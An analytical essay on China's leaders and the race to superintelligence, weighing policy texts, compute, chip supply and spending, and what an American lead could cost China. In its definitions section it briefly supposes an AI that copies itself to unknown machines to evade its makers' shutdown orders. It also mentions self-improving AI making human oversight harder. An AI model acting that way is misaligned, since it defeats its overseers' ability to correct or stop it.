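# What China's leaders would want in a race to superintelligence

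## What is the race to superintelligence, and who in China decides?

The race to superintelligence is the competition, chiefly between the United States and China, to be first to build artificial intelligence that greatly exceeds people in almost every domain that matters. Private companies do most of the building: Anthropic, OpenAI and Google in the United States, and firms such as Moonshot AI, DeepSeek and Alibaba in China. Governments affect the pace through chips, money, law and espionage. Nobody has built a superintelligence, and observers disagree about whether Beijing is trying to. What China's leaders would have reason to do in such a race depends first on how far behind China is and on which of them makes the decisions.

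### The terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that does most cognitive tasks at least as well as capable people. A company could give one such system both its accounts and a patent dispute, and get competent work on each. The usual Chinese term, 通用人工智能, can mean AGI in this sense or merely "general-purpose AI", such as a chatbot that handles many kinds of request. So when a city plan calls for developing 通用人工智能, it may only mean chatbots for local factories.

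Superintelligence (ASI) is AI that is far more capable than people in almost every domain that matters. Chess engines already beat every grandmaster, but only at chess. A superintelligence would similarly outperform the best chemists, generals and negotiators at their work.

An intelligence explosion is rapid progress that keeps accelerating because AI does the work of improving AI. If the next generation of AI takes 12 months to build and each later one takes half as long as the one before (6 months, 3, 1.5 and so on), the total never passes 24 months, however many generations follow. Limits on chips and electricity would eventually break the pattern, though possibly late. A mild form of the effect may have begun. 钛媒体's *美国大模型为何再度领先？* ("Why Are American Models Ahead Again?"), a December 2026 column in a Chinese technology outlet, reports an estimate by the independent evaluator METR that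 Anthropic's models have improved about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. METR thinks the main cause is probably Anthropic's heavy use of AI in its own research.

Loss of control means that an AI system pursues goals its makers did not intend, and they can no longer stop it. For example, engineers might tell an AI to keep a power grid running. If it learned that their shutdown orders interrupt the supply, it might copy itself to machines they do not know about and carry on. In a race, the winner would face this danger as well as the loser.

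A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough for one state to impose its will on all others, including nuclear powers. A state would have one if its AI could find every hostile missile submarine and disable every launch system at the same moment, because no rival could then threaten to retaliate. Being the only state with atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949 did not give the United States such an advantage, since it still could not dictate terms to the Soviet Union.

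### Where the two countries stand in late 2026

The best publicly available models are American. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, gives Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a score of 65 on its Intelligence Index, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Neon 62 each. The strongest Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scores 47 and ranks twelfth, as 钛媒体 notes. Six weeks earlier, it looked almost level with the best American models. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, recorded a score of 55 on its release day, 23 October, behind only Claude Opus 5.5 at 58. Since then, new American models have come out, and Artificial Analysis has rebuilt its index, adding real software engineering, scientific research tasks and more questions that developers cannot see in advance.

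Most analysts prefer to state the gap in months. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) takes the leading open-weight models (those whose trained parameters anyone can download) and finds the first day a publicly available proprietary model had reached the same score. By this method, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind on 3 December. The research group Epoch AI puts the average lag of open-weight models since January 2026 at four months. That figure compares open models with closed ones, so it is only a rough comparison of China with the United States.

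Government testers have found a wider gap. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI 2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and placed it about eight months behind the frontier, while DeepSeek's own results implied a gap of about two months. The difference came largely from the choice of test. On a public set of graduate-level science questions, DeepSeek's model scored 90% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 96%. On a software task that CAISI had built and kept private, the scores were 44% and 78%. CAISI is part of the US government, and so of one of the two rivals, but it fixed its list of tests before seeing the results. In July, CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute found a similar pattern. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Moonshot's previous flagship never gained full control of the target program in 41 attempts at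 writing an attack, while the best American models succeeded in 20 of 41 on average.

So a reasonable estimate of China's lag is three months on public tests and nearer eight on hard tasks that developers cannot prepare for, although CAISI's estimate predates both Kimi K3 and its successor. Both figures leave out models that companies have built but not released, so either side could be further ahead than it looks. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state newspaper China Daily, put the performance gap in October at around 3 percent, a record low. Such percentages depend heavily on the test, and Kimi K3.1 Pro is 28 percent below the leader on the current Artificial Analysis index. Measuring the lag in months can also mislead. If the leader now moves 1.9 times as fast as it used to, three months covers nearly six months of progress at the old pace.

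Some of China's capability also rests on American sources. The LessWrong essay *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (tilmanr and Schaeffer, 2026) distinguishes the progress Chinese laboratories make with domestic chips, talent and data from the progress they owe to smuggled chips, espionage and distillation, which is training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Anthropic disclosed in February that about 24,000 accounts linked to DeepSeek, Moonshot and another Chinese firm, MiniMax, had held more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, according to 钛媒体. The firms have not confirmed all the details, and nobody outside them knows how much distillation helped. The more it helped, the more the gap would widen if American companies shut it off.

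The gap in computing power is much larger than the gap in models. Since 2022, 72% of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, including Chinese-made chips, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, a collection of data and reports. The gap in new production is even wider. Epoch AI expects Huawei, China's main designer of AI chips, to make 1.5 million of them in 2026, compared with 5.9 million from the American firm Nvidia. Huawei's chips are also far weaker, so its output would equal about 880,000 Nvidia H100s (a chip from 2022) against 23 million for Nvidia, or less than 4% of Nvidia's computing power. The main bottleneck is high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that feeds data to the processor. If Huawei had only Chinese-made memory, its share could stay near 1% through 2028.

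In addition to Huawei's output, China has chips that smugglers brought in. By the end of 2025 these were equivalent to about 660,000 H100s, or roughly a third of the country's total, in Epoch AI's median estimate; the plausible range is 290,000 to 1.6 million. Those figures omit computing power that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad, which, as Epoch AI notes, US rules generally permit. Even with generous allowances for both, the United States has several times as much computing power as China, yet Chinese laboratories have stayed within months of the frontier. It is much less certain that they could do so in an intelligence explosion, when computing power would also determine how many AI researchers a country could run.

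### Who decides in China

The Chinese Communist Party (the Party) outranks the state, and its general secretary, Xi Jinping, outranks the rest of the Party. Below him, authority over AI is scattered.

| Who | What they can order | What they can block |
|---|---|---|
| Xi Jinping, Party general secretary, state president and chairman of the Central Military Commission | A change of priority in any body below | Any major decision that reaches him |
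| The Politburo (24 members when the Party chose it in 2022) and its seven-member Standing Committee | The national line, large programmes, senior appointments | Ministry plans that depart from the line |
| The Party's Central Science and Technology Commission | National research priorities and the division of labour among institutes, universities and firms | State backing for rival projects |
| The economic ministries, chiefly the National Development and Reform Commission and the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology | Subsidies, investment funds, siting of data centres, industrial targets | Large investments, power supply, some purchases of foreign chips |
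| The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator | Security reviews, changes to what a model may say | The public launch of a chatbot |
| The Ministry of State Security, which handles both espionage and counter-espionage | Investigations, and help from firms and citizens with intelligence work | Foreign travel by people it considers a security risk |
| The People's Liberation Army | Military AI projects and purchases | Little outside its own domain |
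| Private laboratories | Their own research goals, hiring and model designs | Nothing formally, though they can drag their feet |

The Science and Technology Commission would be the natural body to run a national superintelligence project. The Party created it in 2023. Ding Xuexiang, a member of the Standing Committee, has led it, and the science ministry serves as its office. The commission publishes very little about its meetings, so outsiders might not learn of such a project for some time.

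The internet regulator has more say over products than over research. Its 2023 rules on generative AI require a developer to pass a security assessment before offering the public a service that could sway opinion, and they require content to be in line with "core socialist values". They exempt systems that a developer does not offer to the public in China. A laboratory could therefore train a far more capable model for internal use, including research on the next model, without the regulator's approval under those rules. The regulator can also intervene over hardware, as it did in July 2025 when it summoned Nvidia to answer questions about alleged security flaws in a chip designed for the Chinese market.

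The army answers to the Party's Central Military Commission, which Xi chairs, not to the civilian government. Private laboratories employ most of the engineers who know how to train a frontier model. A serious national effort would need the laboratories' people, the ministries' money and electricity, and the security ministry's protection against spies. Only Xi, with the Politburo behind him, can command all of those at once. His own view of the technology is therefore unusually important, and the quality of the information his subordinates give him also matters.

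### Reading intentions from outside

Foreign analysts seldom see internal documents. They work mostly from published texts, and they give more weight to a text the more officials it binds. In descending order of authority:

1. A speech by Xi. Officials throughout the system must study it and act on it. Editors may publish it months late or only in part, so analysts also ask why it appeared when it did.
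2. A Politburo readout, the short summary that the state news agency Xinhua issues after a meeting. The wording is formulaic, and a phrase that appears or vanishes can mark a change of policy. Disagreements stay out of it.
3. An article in *Qiushi*, the Party's main theoretical journal. The author matters a great deal here. The journal regularly prints Xi's own speeches, which belong in the first rank, while a minister's article shows mainly how that ministry reads the line.
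4. A commentary in *People's Daily*, the Party's newspaper. It explains policy to officials and the public more often than it makes policy. Certain pen names indicate that the paper's editors, and not just one columnist, stand behind the piece.
5. A scholar's essay. Some scholars advise the government, and their essays show which arguments are permissible in public. They commit nobody.
6. A company's announcement, which is mostly for customers, investors and recruits.

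Xi's speeches bind the most people, but they are also the most carefully edited, so authority is no guarantee of candour. Official statements rarely discuss AGI. Geopolitechs' *What is AGI*, a newsletter article by a regular participant in talks between Chinese and Western experts, describes how outsiders fill this gap with their own assumptions, including that China has a secret "Manhattan Project". Companies and scientists, lower on the list, say more about AGI, but their statements are hard to interpret. Companies often have no agreed definition of the term, and executives who use it are frequently giving a personal opinion. Zhu Song-Chun, who heads the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, says that most company figures who invoke AGI do so to raise funds and attract attention. Zhu's own idea of AGI is a simulated child called Tong Tong, who began by handling toys in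 a virtual room and now does household chores. This is far from what Anthropic or OpenAI is building, so a Chinese scientist quoted on AGI may not be talking about AGI as defined above.

Spending and chips offer a separate check on whether China is racing to superintelligence, because they are hard to fake. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia cost about $6.4 billion and holds the equivalent of 81,000 H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026). It has only 7% of the capacity of the world's biggest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Chinese firms could not easily pay for a site that size from their revenue, because the country's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic together earn from AI, by Epoch AI's count. If China were racing, the state would probably make up much of the difference, and spending on that scale would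 be hard to hide completely.

Hardware can also be misleading evidence of a country's goals, because it reflects what the country can get as much as what it wants. Half of the AI chips that Huawei plans to ship in 2026 are specialised for running finished models. Epoch AI traces this design to the memory shortage, since running models can be done with the slower memory that Chinese factories can supply in volume. The chips therefore don't necessarily show that Beijing cares more about using AI than about advancing it. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* likewise attributes the different priorities of Chinese developers to both industry constraints and Beijing's policy focus, which are difficult to separate.

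These limits affect how confident anyone can be. A Politburo readout commits officials to a stated policy. We can only infer why they chose it, and the strength of that inference depends on the evidence. We can only speculate about how they would act if superintelligence were months away, because no government has faced that choice.

### Country, Party and leader

"China's interests" can mean three things. The country's interests are the safety and prosperity of its people and its freedom from foreign coercion. The Party's interest is to keep its monopoly on political power. Xi's personal interests include staying in office, controlling the Party and the army, and being safe from his eventual successor.

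Official language merges the first two. Xi's national security doctrine treats "political security", which in practice means Party rule, as the foundation of everything else. ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026) reports that in a September 2026 article the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, warned of cyberattacks and data leaks, and also that hostile forces could use AI against China's political, institutional and ideological security. A cyberattack on a hospital would harm the country under any government, but a flood of AI-generated "political rumors", which Chen also warned about, is primarily a problem for the Party, and some of them might be true.

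The leader's interests can also differ from the Party's. An AI system that read every official's messages would help the Party find disloyalty, but whoever ran it could also use it against Xi. Outsiders often can't tell which interest is behind a decision. In January 2026 the defence ministry announced an investigation of Zhang Youxia, China's highest-ranking general, who was second only to Xi in the military command. The purge may have served the army's readiness, the Party's discipline or Xi's security, and the announcement would have read much the same in each case.

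## Are China's leaders trying to build superintelligence?

No Chinese leader has publicly named superintelligence as a goal. Specialists who read the same Chinese documents disagree about whether AGI is a national goal, partly because they translate one term differently.

Many analysts think that Beijing wants to spread AI through the economy and is not racing to AGI. Kristy Loke, an independent researcher, and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge made this case in The Wire China in 2025. They reported that most of China's influential policy advisers doubted that AGI was imminent and thought that current methods would probably fall short of it. They also found no sign of heavy investment in anything like the Manhattan Project. Kyle Chan, who studies Chinese industrial policy, reached a similar conclusion in *Does China care about AGI?* (2026) and suggested three reasons for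 the leaders' lack of urgency. They are unsure how fast the technology will advance. They seem to expect that China could catch up quickly even if the United States reached AGI first. And they see AI much like electricity or the internet, which no country "won". In April 2026 Chan told a US House committee that AGI is not the goal of Chinese policymakers.

Others think AGI is already a goal of the state. *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy* (Johnson, 2025), published by the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research institute, argues that adoption and frontier research support each other. Adoption brings in money and public approval, and research gives China technology that no foreigner can cut off. *Wuhan's AI Development* (Hannas, Chang and Chou, 2025), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), goes further and describes AGI as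 a national goal and the two countries as already racing to it.

If the leaders mainly want adoption, we should expect them to set targets for how many people and firms use AI, and to tolerate slower progress at the frontier while a domestic chip industry grows. If they want AGI soon, we should expect them to set targets for what AI can do, and to put scarce chips into a few very large training runs.

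### One term, two meanings

The State Council, China's cabinet, listed 通用人工智能 (usually translated as "artificial general intelligence", or AGI) among the research topics in its 2017 AI plan. The entry covers "data-driven" mathematical models and theories of AGI. Johnson takes this as proof that the Party's idea of frontier AI has included AGI from the start, while Chan considers it a passing mention.

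Heide explains in *Beijing Policy Interest in General Artificial Intelligence is Growing* that translators choose between the strong and the mild meaning based on context.

William Hannas and Huey-Meei Chang of CSET regard the dispute as a distraction. They told Kuo of The Diplomat that their team had studied thousands of Chinese AI documents and found that writers use the Chinese and English terms interchangeably, often adding "AGI" in brackets after the Chinese. The Chinese term's origin supports their view, since Pei Wang proposed it for the same concept that his colleague Ben Goertzel popularised in English as AGI. This is good evidence of what Chinese researchers mean by the term, but weaker evidence of what officials mean, because they took it up later and may use it more loosely.

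A 2023 article in *People's Daily*, which Chan quotes, uses 通用人工智能 loosely. It contrasts the term with specialised AI, which can only do set tasks, and Chan concludes that the milder meaning is the right one. But the article also equates the term with "strong AI", an older name for machines that think as people do. Its example is a system that takes in text, images and speech and applies what it has learned to a new task, some of which GPT-4 could already do in 2023. Both meanings appear in a single paragraph, so the wording alone can't show which one is intended.

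Officials' actions under this heading are a better guide to their aims. In May 2023 Beijing's city government issued measures on 通用人工智能 ("general AI") that promised large-model developers pooled computing power and more training data, and promoted uses in medicine, finance and driving. Any city that wanted a chatbot industry would do much the same. But the measures also backed research on reasoning and on "new paths" to general AI through robots and brain-inspired systems, and this research is closer to AGI in the strong sense.

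Provincial policy looks more ordinary. In December 2023 Inner Mongolia held a contest for applications of 通用人工智能 that drew over 120 companies. Anhui co-hosted another, which drew more than 300 project teams, and offered subsidies to some winners that set up locally. Johnson counts both contests as steps toward AGI becoming a policy goal. But paying start-ups to move to Anhui is normal industrial policy. A good part of Johnson's evidence is also weaker if 通用人工智能 means "general-purpose AI".

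### What the leadership's texts ask for

The Politburo first endorsed 通用人工智能 in April 2023, five months after ChatGPT's release. In the readout of its quarterly meeting on the economy, it asked officials to attach importance to developing the technology, build an "innovation ecosystem" for it and guard against risks. Jiang and Feng, reporting for the South China Morning Post, translated the term as AGI, so English-speaking readers got the stronger meaning. Heide notes that the state-run Economic Daily defined the term as AI with "universality, autonomy, creativity, and learning capability". That definition describes more than a chatbot, but it doesn't specify what level of capability the AI must reach.

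Two years later, the term was missing from a more important text, the readout of a Politburo study session on AI that Xi chaired on 25 April 2025. The session was the Politburo's second on the subject, after one in October 2018. At a study session, an outside expert gives a lecture, followed by discussion and a speech from Xi. CSET's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025) gives the readout in full. Xi asked officials to be "strongly oriented toward applications" and to "persist in being self-reliant". He also wanted China to "win superiority" in AI, which would require breakthroughs in basic theory, methods and tools.

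Johnson emphasises the call for superiority and breakthroughs, and interprets it as tacit approval of AGI. In the more specific text that follows, Xi told officials to concentrate on core technologies, and the readout gives high-end chips and foundational software as examples. China lacks these because of US export controls, and would need them whether or not it wanted AGI. Xi also said that companies should lead the innovation system, which is hard to reconcile with a plan for a central state project.

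Specialists drew different conclusions in *Xi’s Message to the Politburo on AI*, a forum that Stanford University's DigiChina project published soon afterwards. Helen Toner of CSET observed that the readout doesn't mention AGI, superintelligence, or even large language models. The expert lecturer, Zheng Nanning, is a computer-vision researcher of an older school. Loke inferred that Beijing thinks it can win the competition through adoption. Paul Triolo of the Asia Society thought the leaders were increasingly worried about an American attempt to reach AGI first and use it against China, and were responding with their own drive for supremacy. Johanna Costigan of the Paulson Institute thought the leaders tacitly supported AGI, provided that it is economically useful and has basic safeguards.

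Toner's observation is the most reliable of these because anyone can check it. But a readout records what the leaders want officials to hear, and they may have discussed AGI without Xinhua reporting it. The omission still shows that in April 2025 they chose not to give officials AGI as a task.

That August, the State Council turned the emphasis on applications into a programme called "AI Plus", which aims to put AI into science, industry, consumer goods, public services and government. Its main targets are for how widely AI is used. The "penetration rate" of new AI devices and agents should exceed 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. *Inside China's mind on AI* (VandeHei, 2026) describes the second target as integrating AI across 90% of the economy, which is broader than the original. Officials could meet either target with models no better than today's.

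AI Plus does not mention AGI, as Chan points out, and it resembles "Internet Plus", a 2015 programme to spread the internet through industry. Johnson nevertheless concludes that the State Council "effectively designated applied AGI as a national modernization benchmark". The programme does support large scientific models and forecasts a revolutionary leap in productivity, but Johnson has to assume that officials had AGI in mind when they wrote about agents and large models.

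The term returned in the 15th Five-Year Plan, which the government released in March 2026 to set priorities up to 2030. The plan encourages work on agents, robots and other techniques, and in the same sentence calls for "exploring pathways towards AGI development", as translated in *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), a newsletter from the Beijing organisation Concordia AI. Concordia reads "exploring" as a sign that Beijing has no near-term date in mind and is not confident in any one method. Trivium China's *What China's 15th Five-Year Plan says about AGI, chips, and self-reliance* calls this the first explicit reference to AGI in a major national policy document, which is true only if the same term meant something else in 2017.

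The LessWrong post *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan* treats the phrase as a concerning development, but notes that AGI gets less than half a sentence in 140 pages. The plan mentions AI 30 times by Concordia's count and 52 by VandeHei's, mostly in connection with using it. It also calls for developing "general-purpose large models" alongside industry-specific ones, using the same Chinese adjective, 通用, which in that contrast can only mean "general-purpose". The drafters used their strongest language on technological self-reliance, where Trivium China quotes them calling for "extraordinary measures".

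So the stated policy is adoption and self-reliance, with AGI as a research topic. Johnson is right that the leaders want frontier breakthroughs as well as applications, and that the two can support each other. But none of these texts sets a date for AGI or a level of capability for Chinese models to reach. A government that planned to reach AGI within a few years would probably have given its officials at least one of those.

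### What the state pays for

Spending also suggests that China is not racing to build superintelligence. American technology companies are putting hundreds of billions of dollars into data centres to pursue AGI, while Chinese developers, according to Brookings, compete more on efficiency, adoption and the use of AI in physical machines. The Chinese state supports every layer of the industry, from chips to applications, and local governments have set up laboratories such as the Shanghai AI Lab, according to High Capacity, Chan's newsletter. But that support is spread thinly across many places and purposes.

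A shortage of chips could also explain low spending, so the leaders' handling of chips they could get is better evidence of their aims. Nvidia's H200, a much better chip than Huawei's, became available to China, but Chan reports that as of February 2026 officials were letting in only some, to keep a market for Chinese chipmakers. This denied China's best laboratories computing power they could have used immediately.

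A government that expected AGI to decide the balance of power within two years would hardly have done that. One that expected AGI in 15 years might have, because its own chip industry would matter more by then than one extra shipment. The H200 decision is therefore strong evidence against a sprint but only weak evidence against a long-term effort. Johnson's argument still holds if it is about a long-term effort, but the headline claim that AGI is "central" then looks too strong.

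The state funds AGI research directly, much of it on methods that American companies have largely not pursued. The Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence opened in 2020 with support from the city and the science ministry. It studies how an AI could learn many tasks from little data, as a child does, and has chosen not to build very large language models. Its director is Zhu Song-Chun, the creator of the simulated child Tong Tong. CSET found that the institute had recruited about 30 leading scientists trained at American and British universities.

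Wuhan is the main city where the state is trying such ideas. In 2021 the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation, Huawei and a local development zone announced a platform for "autonomously controllable" general AI, intended first for the city's industry and research. The following year Peking University opened an institute there, with Zhu as chief scientist, to build what it calls a large-scale social simulator, a virtual society of millions of software agents that draws on data about individuals, groups and public services. Officials could use it to test a policy before adopting it, or to watch how people move around the city. The developers hope that learning from the whole life of a city will make an AI more general, and that each improvement will make it more useful to the city.

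Hannas and colleagues see this as a route to AGI that American analysts have missed. They may be right about the developers' ambitions, but the developers' computing power is modest. Wuhan's AI computing centre had a capacity of 400 petaflops in September 2024. If that figure refers to 16-bit arithmetic, as such figures in China usually do, the centre was about as powerful as 400 H100s, or half a percent of Huawei's data centre at Horinger. Wuhan expected to have 30 exaflops across all its centres in 2025, which would be roughly 30,000 H100s. The approach may need less computing power than language models do, but there is no public evidence that it produces comparable abilities. The simulator looks more like a tool for governing than a step towards superintelligence.

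Zhu asked for much more in March 2023. As a member of the Chinese People's Political Consultative Conference, an advisory body that meets alongside the legislature, Zhu proposed that China treat AGI as a modern "Two Bombs, One Satellite", the programme begun under Mao that gave China nuclear weapons, missiles and a satellite. ChinaTalk's *AI Proposals at ‘Two Sessions’* translates the proposal, in which Zhu compares AGI's influence to that of an "atomic bomb" in information technology. Zhu wanted the central government to organise research, industry and investment funds around AGI, under domestic control.

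The Politburo's sentence on 通用人工智能 came the following month. The timing suggests that Zhu may have influenced it, but several other delegates had also responded to ChatGPT by proposing large national AI efforts. No public programme on the scale of the bomb project followed. A year later, the state broadcaster CGTN (2024) reported that Zhu was presenting AGI as a typical example of "new quality productive forces", Xi's slogan for growth through advanced technology. By January 2025, according to CSET's translation, *The Race to General Purpose Artificial Intelligence*, Zhu was arguing that the AGI race was also a struggle to control the narrative, and that China should try several routes instead of concentrating on language models. The Five-Year Plan's wording about exploring pathways fits that advice well, but it is not known whether Zhu had any part in it. The leaders seem to have accepted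 a weaker version of the idea, in which AGI deserves research money and a place in the plan but not a crash programme.

### What the companies want

China's AI companies are much more explicit than its leaders. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the company's goal was AGI, and he used the English letters, so his meaning doesn't depend on a translation. The founders of Moonshot and MiniMax have said similar things. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, went further in September 2025, calling AGI a certainty and a new starting point, and saying that AI would go on to become superintelligence "capable of iterative self-improvement". Wu was describing superintelligence in the full sense, including self-improvement, the mechanism behind an intelligence explosion.

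In 2026 self-improvement became an open research goal. *China races against US for AI's holy grail* (Chow, 2026) reported in June that Chinese developers were trying to close the gap with Anthropic, whose Mythos model was getting closer to self-improvement. *China's self-improving AI advances towards AGI* (Li, 2026) reports that Tang Jie, a co-founder of the Beijing laboratory Zhipu (Z.ai in English), has called self-improvement a critical path to AGI while warning that it could make human oversight harder. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training" and that Tencent's chief AI scientist calls self-improvement "a very plain idea". The same post offers the impression that Chinese companies now believe in AGI but do not yet take superintelligence seriously. Wu's speech did take it seriously, at least in words.

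Johnson goes too far in citing Wu's speech as a sign that the "Party-state" considers general intelligence attainable and necessary. Alibaba sells cloud computing and would benefit from a future in which every customer needs vastly more of it. The speech is good evidence of what Alibaba wants its audience to believe, but it doesn't commit any official to anything.

China's leaders could easily stop such talk, but they haven't. Xi met Liang in 2025. Premier Li Qiang invited MiniMax's founder to a meeting in early 2026, within weeks of the company's stock-market listing. The Beijing Municipal Government's *Z.ai's GLM-5.2 Achieves Major Breakthrough* (2026) promotes Zhipu as the first listed company in the world to centre on AGI. The leaders evidently don't regard the pursuit of AGI as disloyal or too dangerous to allow, which supports Costigan's view that they tacitly approve of it.

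China's leaders might also be delegating the work. Xi wants companies to lead innovation, so the lack of a state AGI project may only mean that Alibaba and DeepSeek are supposed to build AGI. This is the best version of Johnson's argument, and the documents alone can't rule it out. But those companies need computing power from the state more than anything else, and when officials had to choose between giving them H200 chips and protecting Chinese chipmakers, they did not put the AI companies first. The record supports, at most, the conclusion that the leaders permit this work and give it some encouragement. That could still have large effects, because a company that got AI to improve itself would bring China closer to superintelligence even if no leader had decided to seek it.

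### What would show a change of course

Much of this evidence dates from 2025 or early 2026. The advisers who doubted that AGI was near had not seen the models of late 2026, and the leaders may be changing their minds. In November the Party journal *Qiushi* published a warning about an "intelligence explosion", a subject absent from the April 2025 readout.

Chan proposes three signs that would suggest Beijing had begun to race: a rush to import chips, central control of computing power, and a move away from open models. State funding on an American scale and a formal target for AI capability would be equally telling, though any of these five signs could also have a more ordinary cause.

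| Sign | Position in 2026 | Duller cause |
|---|---|---|
| Officials import every advanced chip they can get | In February, Beijing was still balancing imports against domestic chips | Huawei can't meet ordinary demand |
| The state takes over companies' data centres for a few huge training runs | No sign of it; a planned national network would link scattered capacity over many years | Provincial data centres stand idle |
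| Leading laboratories stop releasing their best models | Moonshot's best model is open-weight | Companies want to charge for access |
| State money makes up for the laboratories' low revenue | Subsidies and state institutes, but nothing near US spending | A rescue of failing firms |
| The Politburo sets a date or a level of capability for AGI | "Exploring pathways" | A message to foreign governments |

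Several of these signs together would be hard to explain any other way, especially if scarce chips moved from ordinary users to one or two laboratories. The openness of Chinese models is the sign most likely to change first. Laboratory leaders at Shanghai's World AI Conference in 2026 reported no government pressure to close their models, according to Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026), although the press reported that Beijing was considering export restrictions on the most advanced ones. Such restrictions would show that officials had come to see the models as strategic assets, but not that they wanted superintelligence, because governments also restrict exports just to keep things from rivals.

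A change in the words Chinese officials use would be weaker evidence. In September 2026 President Trump began to call AI "super intelligence", and China's foreign ministry replied that it "attaches importance" to the new term, as CNA's *China says it 'respects' Trump's 'super intelligence' switch from AI* (2026) reports. If the term now appears in a Chinese statement about talks with Washington, it may be there out of diplomatic courtesy.

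### Could a secret programme stay secret?

Chan thinks a hidden race to AGI is unlikely, partly because Chinese officials use the term openly, state institutes have it in their names, and a government hiding such a race would have told company founders to stop talking about AGI. This openness shows that AGI research is not taboo in China, but the government could still have a classified project alongside the public ones.

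Scale is a better reason for doubt. By Epoch AI's figures, a data centre to match SpaceX's Colossus 2, the world's biggest, would need the equivalent of about 1.2 million H100s. That is more than Huawei's entire expected output for 2026, and would cost around $90 billion at Horinger's prices. Alibaba, Tencent and other buyers would notice that their chips had not arrived. The site would also need as much electricity as a large city, and satellites can see power lines and cooling equipment. Smuggled chips could supply part of the total, but by Epoch AI's median estimate, all the smuggled chips in China at the end of 2025 would cover little more than half.

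Researchers' behavior could also reveal a secret project. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American journals had stopped printing work on nuclear fission, and guessed that the United States was building a bomb. If China's best AI researchers stopped publishing, or left their companies for employers that nobody could identify, foreign colleagues would probably notice within months. These researchers currently publish papers, give interviews and release models.

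A smaller programme could stay hidden for much longer. A few hundred researchers could work on better algorithms with several thousand chips inside an existing company's data centre, and outsiders would see nothing. The army might run such a group, and Ó hÉigeartaigh has acknowledged that he has no view into China's defence sector. Hannas and colleagues warn that the United States and its allies have no reliable system for tracking Chinese AI. They also argue that China might reach AGI through better algorithms or a different kind of system, without matching American computing power. If that is possible, a search for giant data centres could miss the most important programme.

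## What would China's leaders lose if the United States got there first?

At a Washington event in spring 2025, Harry Krejsa of Carnegie Mellon University asked why competition over AI had not done more to destabilise relations between the United States and China. He said that in Xi's place he would find even a slight American lead "nearly intolerable", given how American laboratories talked about transforming the economy. *China's AI Strategy* (Rinehart, 2025) reports that the panel largely left the question unanswered, and suggests that Chinese officials care more about adoption than about AGI. But if an American superintelligence could disarm China or bring down the Party, that priority would be a terrible mistake, and the leaders would have every reason to abandon it once they recognised the danger.

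### The American argument, read from Beijing

*The Free World Must Prevail* is probably the American text that would most alarm a Chinese planner. It is a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, which the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner published in June 2024. Aschenbrenner wanted to convince Americans that they must beat China to superintelligence. The chapter also describes what the winner could do to the loser, which he wants to be China.

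Aschenbrenner argues that a state with superintelligence would have the equivalent of billions of scientists and engineers working day and night, and could make a century of military progress in less than ten years. He uses the 1991 Gulf War to show how much a technological lead matters. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, about as many troops and tanks as the American-led coalition, and plenty of time to dig in. But the coalition's military technology was 20 to 30 years ahead, and it won the ground war in 100 hours, losing 31 tanks to Iraq's more than 3,000. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive, and that a few months might be enough in a fast intelligence explosion. Chinese generals would take the comparison seriously, because the Gulf War persuaded their predecessors that China's army was obsolete.

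Aschenbrenner also expected the Party to "wake up" to AGI and compete by building power stations and data centres faster than the United States. He thought China could overcome its problems with chips. So far chips have been the harder limit, so China's planners have more reason to think about losing than he allowed.

The idea has spread since 2024. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how American policy circles came to believe that AGI was near, would arrive suddenly and would let whoever got it first dominate for good. This belief helped produce the policy of slowing China down by restricting its access to chips. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) argues that the United States and its allies must stay ahead of the Chinese Communist Party because AI will soon be able to alter the balance of power among nations. *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, an article from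 the Marine Corps University Press, even recommends a "techno-eschatological war philosophy" to help the "Free World" win. Some Americans are sceptical, and Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* questions whether AGI would bring a decisive strategic advantage at all. But a cautious planner in Beijing would give more weight to the company that makes the leading model than to the sceptics.

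### What losing could cost

The gravest loss would be China's nuclear deterrent. Aschenbrenner expects better sensors to find even the quietest submarines and China's road-mobile launchers. Swarms of tiny drones could sabotage missiles on the ground, and robot factories could build thousands of interceptors for each missile that survived. China had about 600 warheads in 2025, roughly a sixth of the American stockpile. If all of them were ready to fire, an American first strike that destroyed 95% and interceptors that stopped 90% of the rest would still let three through, and the prospect of losing three cities would deter almost any president. If both figures rose to 99%, the chance that even one warhead arrived would be about 6%. Washington could then threaten China with little fear of retaliation, which would weaken Beijing's position in every other dispute.

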